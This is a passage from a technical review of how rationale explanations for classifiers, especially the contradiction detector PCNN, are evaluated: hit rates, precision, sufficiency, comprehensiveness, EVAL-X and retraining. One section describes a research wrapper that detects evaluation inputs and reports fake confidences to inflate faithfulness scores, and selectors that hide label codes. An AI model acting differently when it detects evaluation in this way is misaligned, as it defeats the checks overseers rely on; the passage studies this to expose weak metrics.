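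On beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, this complement control raised the accuracy of Lei and colleagues' model from 82.1% to 83.5%, while a classifier with the full text got 87.6%. Accuracy was higher, at 86.2%, when the selector also received a label computed from the full text. But the highlight is then based on the selector's label, and the by-construction argument rules that out. Complement control also works poorly with a fixed K. If an article has a dozen separate contradictions, ten pairs cannot cover them all, and the leftover text will always reveal the label.

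Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor on random parts of the input, so it cannot learn a code that the selector uses to signal the label. Their model, REAL-X, classified 93.8% of the digits correctly. The separately trained predictor was 86.7% accurate on REAL-X's selections and 11.4% accurate on L2X's. Two radiologists ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 chest X-rays and almost always put REAL-X first.

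This training would be wasteful for sentence pairs. If one of an article's 80 pairs is a contradiction, a random set of ten includes it only one time in eight, so the predictor would usually see no contradiction in a contradictory article. The method also doesn't remove all leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best performance possible without leakage on a small artificial problem, and REAL-X and three other methods exceeded it.

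Liu and colleagues train an attacker to find fragments that the predictor assigns to the wrong class, then train the predictor to treat those fragments as uninformative. This makes sense for reviews, where a stray period should not count as evidence for either class. The method would not transfer easily to detecting contradictions. An attacker could select pairs of sentences that don't contradict each other from a contradictory article, and the predictor would correctly find no contradiction in them, so training it to answer "fifty-fifty" would make it worse.

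Jacovi and Goldberg propose predict-select-verify, in which the predictor labels the full text before the selector looks for evidence. The model then checks that the evidence alone produces the same label. Because the label comes first, the selector can't influence it. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) applies a similar idea to tissue slides, training a selector for a finished classifier that stays fixed.

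The highlight now means only that the selected pair supports the label. There may be other evidence, so a contributor who refutes the highlighted pair has not refuted the verdict. The check can also be too easy to pass, since even an empty highlight would pass it in the simplified bridge model.

Predict-select-verify avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from hiding text. On IMDB, the model of Lei and colleagues made 22% more errors than a comparable model given the full text, and FRESH made 15% more. PCNN may not benefit, since it did worse when its predictor received all the pairs.

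Oosterhuis and colleagues offer the strictest fix, a selector that has no access to any input it doesn't select. Their method, SUWR, reveals the input in steps. At each step it chooses what to reveal next using only what it has already revealed, and it cannot hide anything again. They prove that this prevents leakage. In a test on pictures of clothing, SUWR recognized a pair of trousers from two small patches, which were certainly the only parts of the picture it had used.

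The drawback is that the selector makes its first choice before any of the input is revealed, so that choice has to follow the same rule for every input. The later steps also add computation. Looking at a few standard places works for images of clothes, which fill the picture in similar ways, but a contradiction can be anywhere in a document. In a 40-sentence article with one conflicting pair, the selector would usually have to reveal much of the article before it found both sentences, and all of that text would belong in the highlight.

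## Evaluation by case studies and by agreement with human evidence

PCNN's design does not guarantee that the displayed pair is the reason for the label, so showing that it is requires evidence from the trained model's output. Hsu and colleagues offer a case study of six articles. PCNN correctly labeled two of them self-contradictory, missed the contradiction in two others and wrongly labeled the last two self-contradictory. The researchers print the top-scoring pair for each article and add their own bolding to the words that appear to conflict.

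### Six examples from PCNN

One of the correct verdicts is for the article on *The Silent Scream*, a 1979 film. According to the first sentence of the pair, the film opened in a few theaters in Victor, Texas, on November 23, 1979, and in Bismarck, North Dakota, on January 30, 1980. The second sentence gives the release date as January 18, 1980. Both sentences could be true, since a film can open in a few towns before its general release, but with the dates in bold they look like a clear contradiction.

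One of the misses is the article on Arthur Desmond. The first sentence of its pair says that the facts of his birth are "problematic" and that he hid his origins. The second begins "Whatever his real origins" and gives the first firm evidence of his life, a run for parliament in Hawke's Bay. Hsu and colleagues write that PCNN "also feels" that these sentences do not contradict each other, and that this explains the label "no contradiction". Yet PCNN gave this pair the highest contradiction score in the article. Hsu and colleagues don't report the score, which may still have been low. If the article's contradiction tag was right, the contradiction is somewhere else, and highlighting this pair would not help an editor find it.

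The article on Calcio Fiorentino, an early form of football from Florence, is a false alarm. One passage says that players try to force as many opponents as possible into submission, and the other says that two players may not attack the same opponent. These rules are compatible, because a team can pin many opponents one on one. Hsu and colleagues write that PCNN "is confused by" the two passages. They may be right, but the word "prohibited" could also have raised the score, or the label could have come mostly from the other nine pairs.

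In each case, the researchers judge whether the two sentences conflict and then attribute a similar judgment to the model. It is hard to see what result would have counted against their interpretation, because they take a conflicting pair to explain a positive label, a harmless pair to explain a negative one, and a harmless pair with a positive label to show that the model was confused. They do not report the scores, attention weights or probabilities, which would at least have shown how strongly PCNN rated each pair.

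The case studies also cover only six of about 442 test articles, and Hsu and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. None of the six is a consistent article that PCNN labeled correctly. A stronger study would mix PCNN's top pairs with random pairs from the same paragraphs and ask people who don't know the labels which pairs conflict. This would show whether the top pairs conflict more often than random ones, though not whether the labels depend on them.

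### Documents with an inserted contradiction

A larger evaluation needs documents with the contradictory sentences marked, which the WikiContradiction dataset lacks. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, created such documents by putting contradictions into consistent news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 wrote statements that contradicted the text, and a program added one to each document or replaced the original sentence with it, keeping only versions that still read fluently. Annotators saw the relevant sentences highlighted and checked that each document contradicted itself. The collection has 449 contradictory documents and 442 consistent ones.

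Li and colleagues set language models three tasks:

- **Binary judgment:** answer yes or no to whether the document contradicts itself.
- **Top-k:** given a document that contains a contradiction, list the five sentences most likely to reveal it.
- **Judge then find:** answer yes or no and, if the answer is yes, quote the evidence.

They count a hit when the model's evidence includes the inserted sentence. The evidence doesn't have to include the sentence that the inserted one contradicts, because the inserted sentence may conflict with several parts of the document. This criterion is reasonable for a list of sentences but too lenient for a highlighted pair. If "Construction began in 1934" were the inserted sentence in the bridge article, pairing it with "It carries cars between the two halves of the town" would count as a hit, although the two sentences don't contradict each other.

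In the top-k task, GPT-4 listed the inserted sentence for 70.2% of the contradictory documents. PaLM2 managed 48.2%, GPT-3.5 42.8% and LLaMAv2 20.4%, while choosing five sentences at random would give 16%. These models are now several generations old, but their results on the third task still illustrate how far a label and its evidence can come apart. In this task, Li and colleagues calculate the hit rate only over the contradictory documents that a model correctly flagged. Three of the models compare as follows:

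| Model | Contradictory documents flagged | F1 of the labels | Hit rate among those flagged | Flagged with the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 54% | 92.7% | 35.6% |
| PaLM2 | 83% | 64% | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| LLaMAv2 | 95% | 65% | 14.5% | 13.8% |

LLaMAv2 has the best F1 but gives by far the worst evidence. It also flagged about 98% of the consistent documents as contradictory, and labeling every document contradictory would have given an F1 of 67%. Hsu and colleagues evaluated PCNN with F1 and similar label scores, which give full credit for a correct label even when the highlighted sentences don't contradict each other.

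Human readers did not do especially well either. Li and colleagues gave them 150 of the documents, half of which were contradictory. The readers flagged 27 of the 75 contradictory documents and quoted the inserted sentence in 20. GPT-4 flagged 30 and identified the right evidence in 26. The annotators had an easier task because they only had to judge sentences that were already highlighted.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted contradictions may not resemble the ones that editors create by accident. The distances between conflicting sentences also suit PCNN poorly, because in 155 documents the sentences are more than four sentences apart, and PCNN's same-paragraph rule would probably exclude many of these pairs. GPT-4 did best on this group in the top-k task, with a hit rate of 89.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the type of contradiction explains this result better than the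 distance does.

### Hits, precision and recall

A model could get a perfect hit rate by quoting the whole document. Tan and colleagues therefore add two measures. Let E be the set of sentences marked as evidence in a document and Ê the set that the model returns. Then

hit = 1 if Ê contains all of E, and 0 otherwise

evidence precision = |E ∩ Ê| / |Ê|

evidence recall = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

Here |E ∩ Ê| is the number of sentences in both sets. Precision is low when the model returns many irrelevant sentences. Recall increases with each evidence sentence the model finds, while a hit requires all of them.

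Tan and colleagues average each measure in two ways, over all contradictory documents and over only those that the model correctly flagged. The two averages differ by a factor equal to the true positive rate, the share of contradictory documents that the model flags:

hit rate (all) = true positive rate × hit rate (flagged)

The same equation holds for precision and recall. It follows from the rule that a model returns no evidence for a document it classifies as negative. Every missed document then adds zero to the sum, so the two averages have the same numerator but different denominators. PCNN returns ten pairs for every article, so an evaluator would have to discard the pairs from articles that PCNN labels consistent before using the equation.

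Tan and colleagues' measures show the drawback of a large K. Suppose a pair model correctly flags ten documents, each with one contradictory pair. The model ranks that pair first in four documents, second to fifth in three, sixth to tenth in two, and below tenth in one. Suppose also that no sentence appears in more than one selected pair and that changing K does not change the labels.

| K | Sentences returned | Documents with a hit | Hit rate | Precision |
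|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

When K is 10, a document with a hit has 2 relevant sentences out of 20, so its precision is 0.1. Nine such documents and one with a precision of zero average 0.09. If the model also missed two contradictory documents, its true positive rate would be 10/12 and its hit rate over all twelve would be 0.90 × 10/12 = 0.75.

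K = 10 is best by hit rate and K = 1 by precision. The choice depends on how many harmless sentences an editor is willing to read to find the real conflict. The choice of K can also change which model performs best. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can locate errors inserted into scientific papers. On papers from outside machine learning, GPT-5 did best when each model could name up to ten passages, but DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 and Grok 4 beat it when the limit was three.

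Tan and colleagues tested two models on Li and colleagues' documents with direct prompting, which means simply asking for a verdict and for the contradictory sentences:

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.763 | 0.616 |
| Hit rate, all contradictory documents | 0.536 | 0.412 |
| Hit rate, flagged documents | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| Precision, all contradictory documents | 0.267 | 0.197 |
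| Precision, flagged documents | 0.349 | 0.319 |

Each document has only one marked sentence, so recall equals the hit rate, and precision looks worse than it is. The prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other, so an ideal answer contains the inserted sentence and the one it contradicts. Only the inserted sentence counts as correct, so the ideal answer's precision is 0.5. If GPT-4o had returned exactly two sentences every time, its hit rate of 0.703 would have given a precision of 0.352, almost the same as the actual 0.349. The low precision therefore seems to come mostly from the annotation and the missed contradictions, not from long lists of irrelevant sentences.

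Redact-and-retry deletes the sentences GPT-4o has quoted and asks it again. This raised the average number of sentences it returned per flagged contradictory document from 2.1 to 6.4. As expected, its hit rate over all contradictory documents rose, from 0.536 to 0.634, and its precision fell, from 0.267 to 0.203.

Tan and colleagues also joined pairs of self-contradictory documents to create 224 documents with two inserted sentences each. With direct prompting, GPT-4o flagged 87.7% of these but never quoted both inserted sentences, so its hit rate was zero. Its recall was 0.351. It returned about two sentences on average, which is enough for one inserted sentence and the sentence it contradicts, but not for two such pairs. The hit rate gives no credit for quoting only one inserted sentence, but an editor could have used many of the answers to fix one of the two contradictions.

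None of these measures covers consistent documents. GPT-4o flagged 39.9% of them and quoted about two sentences from each, but those quotations do not affect its hit rate, precision or recall. For PCNN, the measures would miss most of the misleading pairs in a realistic collection, because most of its highlights would come from consistent articles.

### Results from newer work

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, trained two small language models to refer to more of the document while reasoning. Their training also rewarded correct evidence and penalized a correct "yes" that came with the wrong evidence. On Li and colleagues' documents, the hit rate among flagged documents rose from 0.544 to 0.661 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.514 to 0.665 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

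The equation from Tan and colleagues shows that this understates the change. Llama originally flagged only 18.3% of the contradictory documents and found the right evidence in 54.4% of those, so it got both the label and the evidence right for 10% of the contradictory documents. After training, it flagged 68.3% and got both right for 45%. Most of the improvement came from flagging more documents.

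The hit rate is a weaker sign of faithfulness when the model was trained on human evidence. Such a model can learn to quote the sentence annotators would mark even if its label doesn't depend on that sentence. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example, the selector learned to imitate human highlights in this way.

Researchers have tested stronger models on errors inserted into other kinds of documents. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), GPT-5 recovered 64% of the inconsistencies experts inserted into long technical documents. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors inserted into 24 scientific papers when prompted directly, and 71.6% as part of a reviewing system. The second test includes faulty reasoning and altered equations as well as contradictions, so these rates are not comparable with GPT-4o's 0.536.

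GPT-5 also found problems that nobody had inserted. It made 196 suggestions about 50 papers, and the researchers judged 136 to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. A comparison with inserted errors alone would count all 136 as false positives. Sentences outside the annotation can therefore contradict each other, and low precision can partly reflect incomplete annotation.

### Overlap with marked passages

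When highlights consist of words or passages, requiring an exact match with the annotation is too strict, because one extra word would make the match fail. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues use three scores that allow partial matches.

Suppose annotators mark a passage of 10 words, and a model highlights 12 words, 8 of which are in the marked passage. **Intersection over union** divides the 8 shared words by the 14 in either passage, giving 0.57. ERASER counts anything above 0.5 as a match and calculates an F1 from the matches. **Token F1** compares individual words, so precision is 8/12, recall is 8/10, and the F1 is 0.73. For models that score every word's importance instead of selecting words, ERASER uses the **area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC). It combines precision and recall at different score cut-offs into one number, which is high if the marked words have the highest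 scores.

These scores work badly for contradictions. If annotators mark sentences A and B and a model highlights A and C, one of the two sentences matches exactly, so precision and recall are both 0.5. The model gets half credit for a pair that may not conflict at all. A fairer score for sentence pairs would count A and B as one item that the model either finds or doesn't.

People also disagree somewhat about what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranges from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for fact-checking. Evidence selected by a model may therefore differ from one annotator's marks but match another's.

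DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with people does not show that a model relied on the highlighted text. But for models that pass only selected text to a predictor, they report only agreement as a measure of the highlights, because they regard such models as faithful by construction. If that argument fails for one of the reasons in the previous section, their results for these models provide no evidence about faithfulness.

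Some work defines explainability as agreement with human evidence. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, studied 99,125 highlights that specialists had marked in cancer pathology reports as evidence for where a cancer began. They measured a model's explainability by how much of the specialists' highlights it covered, but warned that a plausible highlight may not be faithful. A specialist's highlight shows why the diagnosis is correct, but a model could reach the same diagnosis from other text, such as the name of the clinic.

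### A legal expert's ratings

Researchers can ask an expert to judge a highlight directly instead of comparing it with an annotation. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, did this for a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, with an F1 of 0.77. They used two highlighting methods. MaRC, the mask optimization of Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for the best highlight for each text separately. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and picks one for each document.

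The study used ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One expert, who knew the outcome but not the court's reasoning, marked the facts that supported that outcome. A second expert then saw only the text highlighted by the first expert, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that there was one.

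The answer to both questions was no in nine of the ten cases for ISR and in seven for MaRC. Many of the highlights were fragments such as "family . 12 . on 15", or clauses that stopped just before the important legal term. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long, uninterrupted passages that kept the order of events. These were much more sufficient than MaRC's highlights, even though they contained fewer words.

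MaRC did much better on automatic tests of faithfulness. Namazov and colleagues use versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness in which higher scores are better. MaRC scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, while randomly chosen highlights scored 0.25 and 0.45.

The expert's ratings do not contradict these scores, because the model may have based its predictions on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer. Namazov and colleagues lean toward this interpretation and consider it a reason not to use such models in real cases. But MaRC chooses its highlights by optimizing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so its high scores on those measures are partly a result of its design. One expert rated only ten cases, which is enough to show that many highlights were unusable but not to estimate how often this happens.

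Expert ratings are expensive, and Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them. The best agreement with the expert on sufficiency was a κ of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), which is too uncertain to justify the substitution.

PCNN's highlights would avoid the worst of these problems because they are whole sentences, which are readable. Readability would probably improve the highlights' ratings without making them more faithful, so raters may prefer sentence pairs to fragments even when the fragments describe the model's behavior better.

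### A match without dependence, and the reverse

Case studies, hit rates, overlap scores and expert ratings all measure whether a highlight is plausible or useful to a person. In the bridge article with the impossible dates, annotators would mark the sentences about 1931 and 1934. Whether a highlight matches that annotation and whether the label depends on the highlight are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

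| | The label depends mainly on the highlighted pair | The label depends mainly on another pair |
|---|---|---|
| **The highlight matches the annotation** | The display shows the dates, and the dates produced the label | The display shows the dates, but the cars produced the label |
| **The highlight does not match** | The display shows the cars, and the cars produced the label | The display shows the cars, but the dates produced the label |

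The hit rate is 1 for both cells in the top row and 0 for both in the bottom row, so it doesn't distinguish between the columns. In the simplified linear version of PCNN, the dates had the higher score but the cars added more to the total. That version belongs in the top right cell if the display shows only the top pair.

DeYoung and colleagues' results probably include a real example of the top right cell. For a model that reads reports of medical trials, ranking words by attention weight matched the doctors' annotations far better than chance, with an AUPRC of 0.506 compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. But removing the highlighted words hardly changed the model's confidence (comprehensiveness of −0.002). The model was poor, with an F1 of 0.429, and removing the top words from any ranking had little effect. Still, removing the words ranked highest by gradients had a larger effect (0.046),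 even though that ranking barely agreed with the doctors (AUPRC of 0.016).

The bottom left cell contains cases where a model uses evidence that people would not choose. The selection model of Lei and colleagues, trained on film reviews without human highlights, had an F1 of 0.920 for its labels but an intersection-over-union F1 of only 0.012. Its predictor received only the selected words, even though they bore little resemblance to the passages that people had marked. LLaMAv2's wrong evidence could belong in this cell too. If the model answered yes because it mistook two harmless sentences for a contradiction, quoting those sentences would accurately report its reason, even though the reason was bad.

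The hit rate and precision are therefore useful to an editor, who needs to know the row. They don't help a contributor who is disputing a label and needs to know the column.

Agreement may provide some indirect evidence about the columns. GPT-4 flagged only 39% of the contradictory documents but quoted the right sentence in 92.7% of those. A natural explanation is that it tended to answer yes only when it had located the contradiction. This fits its result on the simpler task, where Li and colleagues did not ask for evidence and it flagged only 8% of the same documents. But some contradictions are easier than others, and an easy one could lead to both a correct label and a correct quotation without either depending on the other. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to repair the contradiction and check whether the label changes.

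## Evaluation by changing the input and watching the verdict

An evaluator can test whether a label depends on a highlighted pair by changing the article and running the model again. The sufficiency test deletes everything except the highlight, and the comprehensiveness test deletes only the highlight. Both tests give odd results when a model always selects K pairs.

### Keeping only the selected sentences

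If an evaluator keeps every sentence of the K selected pairs in its original paragraph and deletes the rest, PCNN's probability stays the same, ties aside. This follows from the equations that Hsu and colleagues published, because a pair's score depends only on its two sentences. Deletion creates no new pairs, so the same pairs are selected and the predictor gets the same vectors. Sufficiency, m(x) − m(r), is therefore 0, which counts as perfect. In the bridge article with K = 2, the selected pairs are the dates (s1 and s4) and the cars (s2 and s5). Deleting s3, the sentence about four years of building, leaves six pairs. The four unselected pairs all score below 0.31, so the selection doesn't change and the probability stays at 0.83.

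This perfect score is uninformative, because a PCNN with random scoring weights would select arbitrary pairs, and their sentences would also have a sufficiency of zero. However, the proof depends on encoding each sentence separately. If an encoder read the whole article at once, deleting s3 could change the vectors of the other sentences, and sufficiency would be worth measuring.

The proof also fails if the evaluator keeps only the first pair, which is the one Hsu and colleagues display. The predictor then receives one vector instead of K. In the simplified linear version of the bridge example, the dates had an attention weight of 0.4 and added 0.2 to the total. When the dates are the only pair, softmax gives them a weight of 1, so they add 0.5, the total is 0.79 and the probability is 0.69. If the program divides by the number of pairs present instead of by K, they add 1.0 and the probability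 is 0.78. The earlier calculation kept their contribution fixed at 0.2 and gave a probability of 0.62. These three probabilities give sufficiencies of 0.14, 0.05 and 0.21, so the result for the same pair in the same model can depend on how the model handles short inputs.

### Deleting a pair promotes another

Comprehensiveness has a different problem. When an evaluator deletes a selected pair, the model replaces it with the next-ranked pair.

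In the bridge article, the pair about cars (s2 and s5) adds 1.1 to the total, more than any other pair. Without that contribution, the probability would be 0.62, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.21. But deleting s2 and s5 leaves s1, s3 and s4, and the model then selects s3 and s4 ("The builders needed four years to finish it" and "Construction began in 1934") as its second pair. If this pair adds 0.9, the probability is 0.80 and comprehensiveness is only 0.03. The pair that contributed most to the label seems almost irrelevant because another pair replaced it.

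The same happens in a full-size article of, say, 40 sentences in paragraphs of five. Deleting the two sentences of the top pair removes seven of the 80 scored pairs, so the predictor still gets ten pairs. Even if the evaluator deletes all ten selected pairs and they contain 20 different sentences, at least 18 scored pairs remain. Comprehensiveness then compares the model's output on the ten highest-scoring pairs with its output on the ten best replacements, so it doesn't show what the model would do without any suspicious pairs.

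A low score can therefore have several causes. To separate them, change s5 to "No car has ever been allowed on it", so that the article has two real contradictions, one about dates and one about cars. Three invented models all give it a probability of 0.83:

| What the label depends on | Delete the dates (s1, s4) | Repair only the cars | Repair both conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either contradiction (redundancy) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
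| The cars, although the dates rank first (wrong ranking) | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Something other than contradiction | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Deleting the top pair gives a comprehensiveness of zero for all three models, and only the repairs distinguish them. The displayed dates are a reason for the first model's label, though not the only one. They have no effect on the second model's label, and the third model's label is wrongly presented as a finding of contradiction.

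The redact-and-retry method of Tan and colleagues deletes the sentences a language model has quoted as evidence and prompts it again, which gives some idea of how often a verdict can persist after such deletions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.95 retries before its verdict changed to no for contradictory documents, and 2.88 for consistent documents that it had wrongly flagged. For LLaMA3.2-90B the averages were 2.47 and 2.55. Each contradictory document contained only one inserted contradiction, yet the verdict usually persisted after the first quoted sentences were deleted, and it did so about as often when it was wrong. This is similar to promotion but not an instance of it, because a language model has no fixed K.

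### Repairing the conflict instead

Deleting two contradictory sentences removes the contradiction, but also their wording, their topic and every other pair they belong to. Changing 1934 to 1927 in s4 removes the contradiction and leaves nearly everything else in place.

Repair and deletion can lead to different conclusions. If the scorer gives a high score to any two sentences that mention different years, s1 and s4 stay in the top two after the repair, and the probability hardly changes. Deleting them might still lower the probability sharply and make the highlight look faithful. The label did depend on those sentences, but for a reason that a reader would not guess.

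Any edit may shift the probability slightly, so a repair needs to be compared with an edit of the same size that preserves the conflict, such as changing 1934 to 1935. Repairing the other sentence instead, by changing the opening from 1931 to 1938, also helps. Both repairs make the article consistent, so both should lower the probability. If only one does, the model is probably responding to the wording of the sentence edited in that repair.

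### Unfamiliar inputs

A model learns from complete documents, so its training only partly determines how it behaves on fragments. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) argues that a model is unlikely to use the same reasoning on a damaged text as on the original. A fall in probability may therefore reflect the damage rather than the importance of the missing words.

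The problem should be milder for sentence pairs than for words, because deleting whole sentences leaves grammatical text. In PCNN, deleting a sentence cannot change the vectors of the remaining sentences, since each is encoded separately. The predictor still receives an unfamiliar set of vectors, and a single pair is an extreme case because it almost always received ten in training. An evaluator could avoid this by combining the displayed pair with nine pairs from consistent articles, which separate encoding makes easy.

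Another remedy, proposed by Hase and colleagues, is to also train the model on copies of the training examples with random parts hidden, so that partial inputs are no longer new to it. When the task is to detect contradictions, this introduces wrong labels. If each sentence has a 10% chance of being deleted, an article with one contradictory pair loses at least one of the two sentences in 19% of the copies. Those copies are consistent but still carry the label "self-contradictory".

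### Perfect scores without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed how far unfamiliar inputs can distort the scores. They built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The first part of the wrapper is a case detector, a BERT model trained to recognize whether a text is an original document, a highlight on its own, or a document with its highlight removed. For the last two, it also identifies the label that the highlight was meant to explain, so with two labels there are five cases.

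For an original document, the wrapper returns the classifier's answer. It reports a confidence of 1 in the label for a highlight on its own and 0 for a document without its highlight. Predictions and explanations for original documents therefore stay the same, while both scores improve.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures. The two then add up to m(r) − m(x without r), which can't exceed 1. The highlights were the top 10% of words according to attention weights, two other standard methods (integrated gradients and LIME) or random choice. These are the results for film reviews, on which the F1 of the labels was 92.4 with or without the wrapper:

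| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, before | With wrapper | Sum of both scores, before | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random words scored higher than every method did without it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sum for LIME rose from 0.16 to 1.00, the maximum. Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness. When the highlighted words were removed from film reviews, the classifier's average confidence in its label was 77.7% without the wrapper and 1.6% with it. Sufficiency had less room to improve because confidence based on the highlights alone was already 85.8%. On two other datasets, the detector misclassified some ordinary texts as altered, and F1 fell by up to 1.5 points.

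The experiment shows that an explanation can get a good score even if its highlight is arbitrary, which matters most when developers optimize for the score. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because nobody trains a wrapper like this by accident. With a pair model, a wrapper could easily recognize an article cut down to two sentences by its length alone. It would be much harder to detect that a 40-sentence article had lost two sentences, and even harder to detect that a single date had been corrected.

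### An evaluator trained on partial inputs

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs and to catch selectors that encode the label. EVAL-X is a separate classifier, trained to predict the true label from inputs in which each part is hidden with probability one half. During evaluation, it receives only the highlight. It should recover the label if the highlight contains real evidence, but fail if the highlight is a code shared only by the selector and its predictor, because it never learned that code.

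This test revealed L2X's single-pixel code. On the same handwritten digits, the accuracy of INVASE, another jointly trained model, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

Hsia and colleagues found two codes that EVAL-X misses, counting a code as detected if accuracy fell by more than ten points. Both start from the label that an ordinary classifier, with an accuracy of 92.5%, has predicted for a film review. The first code highlights the words most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten words and 92.4% with 100. For the second code, they trained four imitations of EVAL-X and highlighted words from which most of the imitations predicted that label. With 50 words, the real EVAL-X was 83.0% accurate. Someone with access to EVAL-X itself would need only one word per review.

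It is debatable whether the first method is a code, since words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. But the method chooses these words without checking what the classifier used. EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted text supports the label, and a classifier can reach the same label from different text.

EVAL-X would also suit contradictions poorly, for the same reason as REAL-X. Both sentences of a contradictory pair would survive in only a quarter of the training copies, so the evaluator would probably do little better than chance, and its failure on a highlight would not be evidence against that highlight.

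### Retraining after removal

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests a model on the kind of altered inputs it saw in training. The evaluator removes the supposedly important parts from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If the removed parts mattered, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after random removal.

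*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts this to text recursively. Each round masks more of the highest-ranked words, retrains the model and recomputes the ranking. Recomputing it helps with redundancy, because the next round can find and mask a word that became important only after its substitute disappeared. A measure passes if accuracy, averaged over five training runs, falls below the level for random masking. The procedure was practical for RoBERTa-base and a small recurrent network, but would be difficult for large language models and for slow explanation methods.

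The main objection to retraining, made by Hsia and colleagues, is that the retrained model is no longer the model that needed explaining. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common scheme for faithfulness criteria because it intervenes on the model. Jethani and colleagues add that a retrained model can learn whatever code the selector used.

Such a code could arise unintentionally in PCNN. If most of the top pairs in each contradictory article share one false sentence, removing the pairs deletes fewer sentences from those articles than from consistent ones, and the retrained model could use the difference. PCNN was also only 13 points above chance, so its accuracy has little room to fall. At best, retraining would show that top pairs generally contain more information about the label than random pairs do, but a contributor disputing one article's label needs evidence about that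 article and the model that labeled it.

### Erasing words partially

Another objection to full deletion, from Zhao and Aletras, is that two explanations that highlight the same words get the same score even if they rank those words differently. Their soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness instead erase part of every word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. Soft sufficiency keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's importance. If "awful" has an importance of 0.9 and "film" 0.2, soft sufficiency keeps about 90% of the first embedding and 20% of the second. Soft comprehensiveness removes each number with that probability, so more important words lose more.

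To compare the metrics, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one preferred a real explanation to a random one, over five explanation methods and four datasets:

| Metric | Full deletion | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better, but random guessing would score 0.5. Either the metrics are weak or the explanations were often no better than random ones. This comparison can't show which, because it assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones.

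Researchers still use both the full-deletion and soft versions of these measures, which can rank models differently. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for classifiers of offensive language. On Portuguese comments about politicians, the SRA model, trained on the words that most annotators had marked, had a comprehensiveness of 0.454 with full deletion. The MRP model, trained on the words that any annotator had marked, had 0.218. The soft version reversed the order, with 0.430 for SRA and 0.606 for MRP. The two versions of sufficiency also ranked the models in opposite orders. Each figure comes from one training run.

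Partial erasure would suit PCNN poorly because its pair vector includes the difference between the two sentence embeddings. Erasing some of the numbers in only one embedding would change that difference and might raise the contradiction score of two sentences that agree.

### Sufficiency and the value of a highlight for training

If a low sufficiency value means that a highlight is informative, training a model to attend to such highlights should help it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using human highlights from six datasets and four language models of similar size. They measured the sufficiency of the highlights, then retrained each model with an added penalty when its attention departed from the highlighted words.

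The additional training improved average performance in six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the model. The expected relation between sufficiency and improvement didn't appear. For BERT, performance tended to improve more on datasets with better sufficiency, but the correlation of −0.49 came from only six data points and was not significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

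For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they had predicted. On the task where the training helped BERT most, recognizing arguments on new topics, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the 10% of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the 10% with the best. For ModernBERT's best task, the gap was 1 point. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects how the surrounding text affects the prediction, and they rename it "contextual impact".

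Part of this gap follows from how the value is calculated. They use the probability of the correct label, where DeYoung and colleagues use that of the predicted one. With two labels, a value of 0.6 is possible only if the full text gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6, which means the model is right, while −0.6 is possible only if the model is wrong. Regardless of the gap, good sufficiency is not a reason to expect that training PCNN on contradictory pairs marked by people in Wikipedia articles would improve it.

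### Tagged and repaired articles

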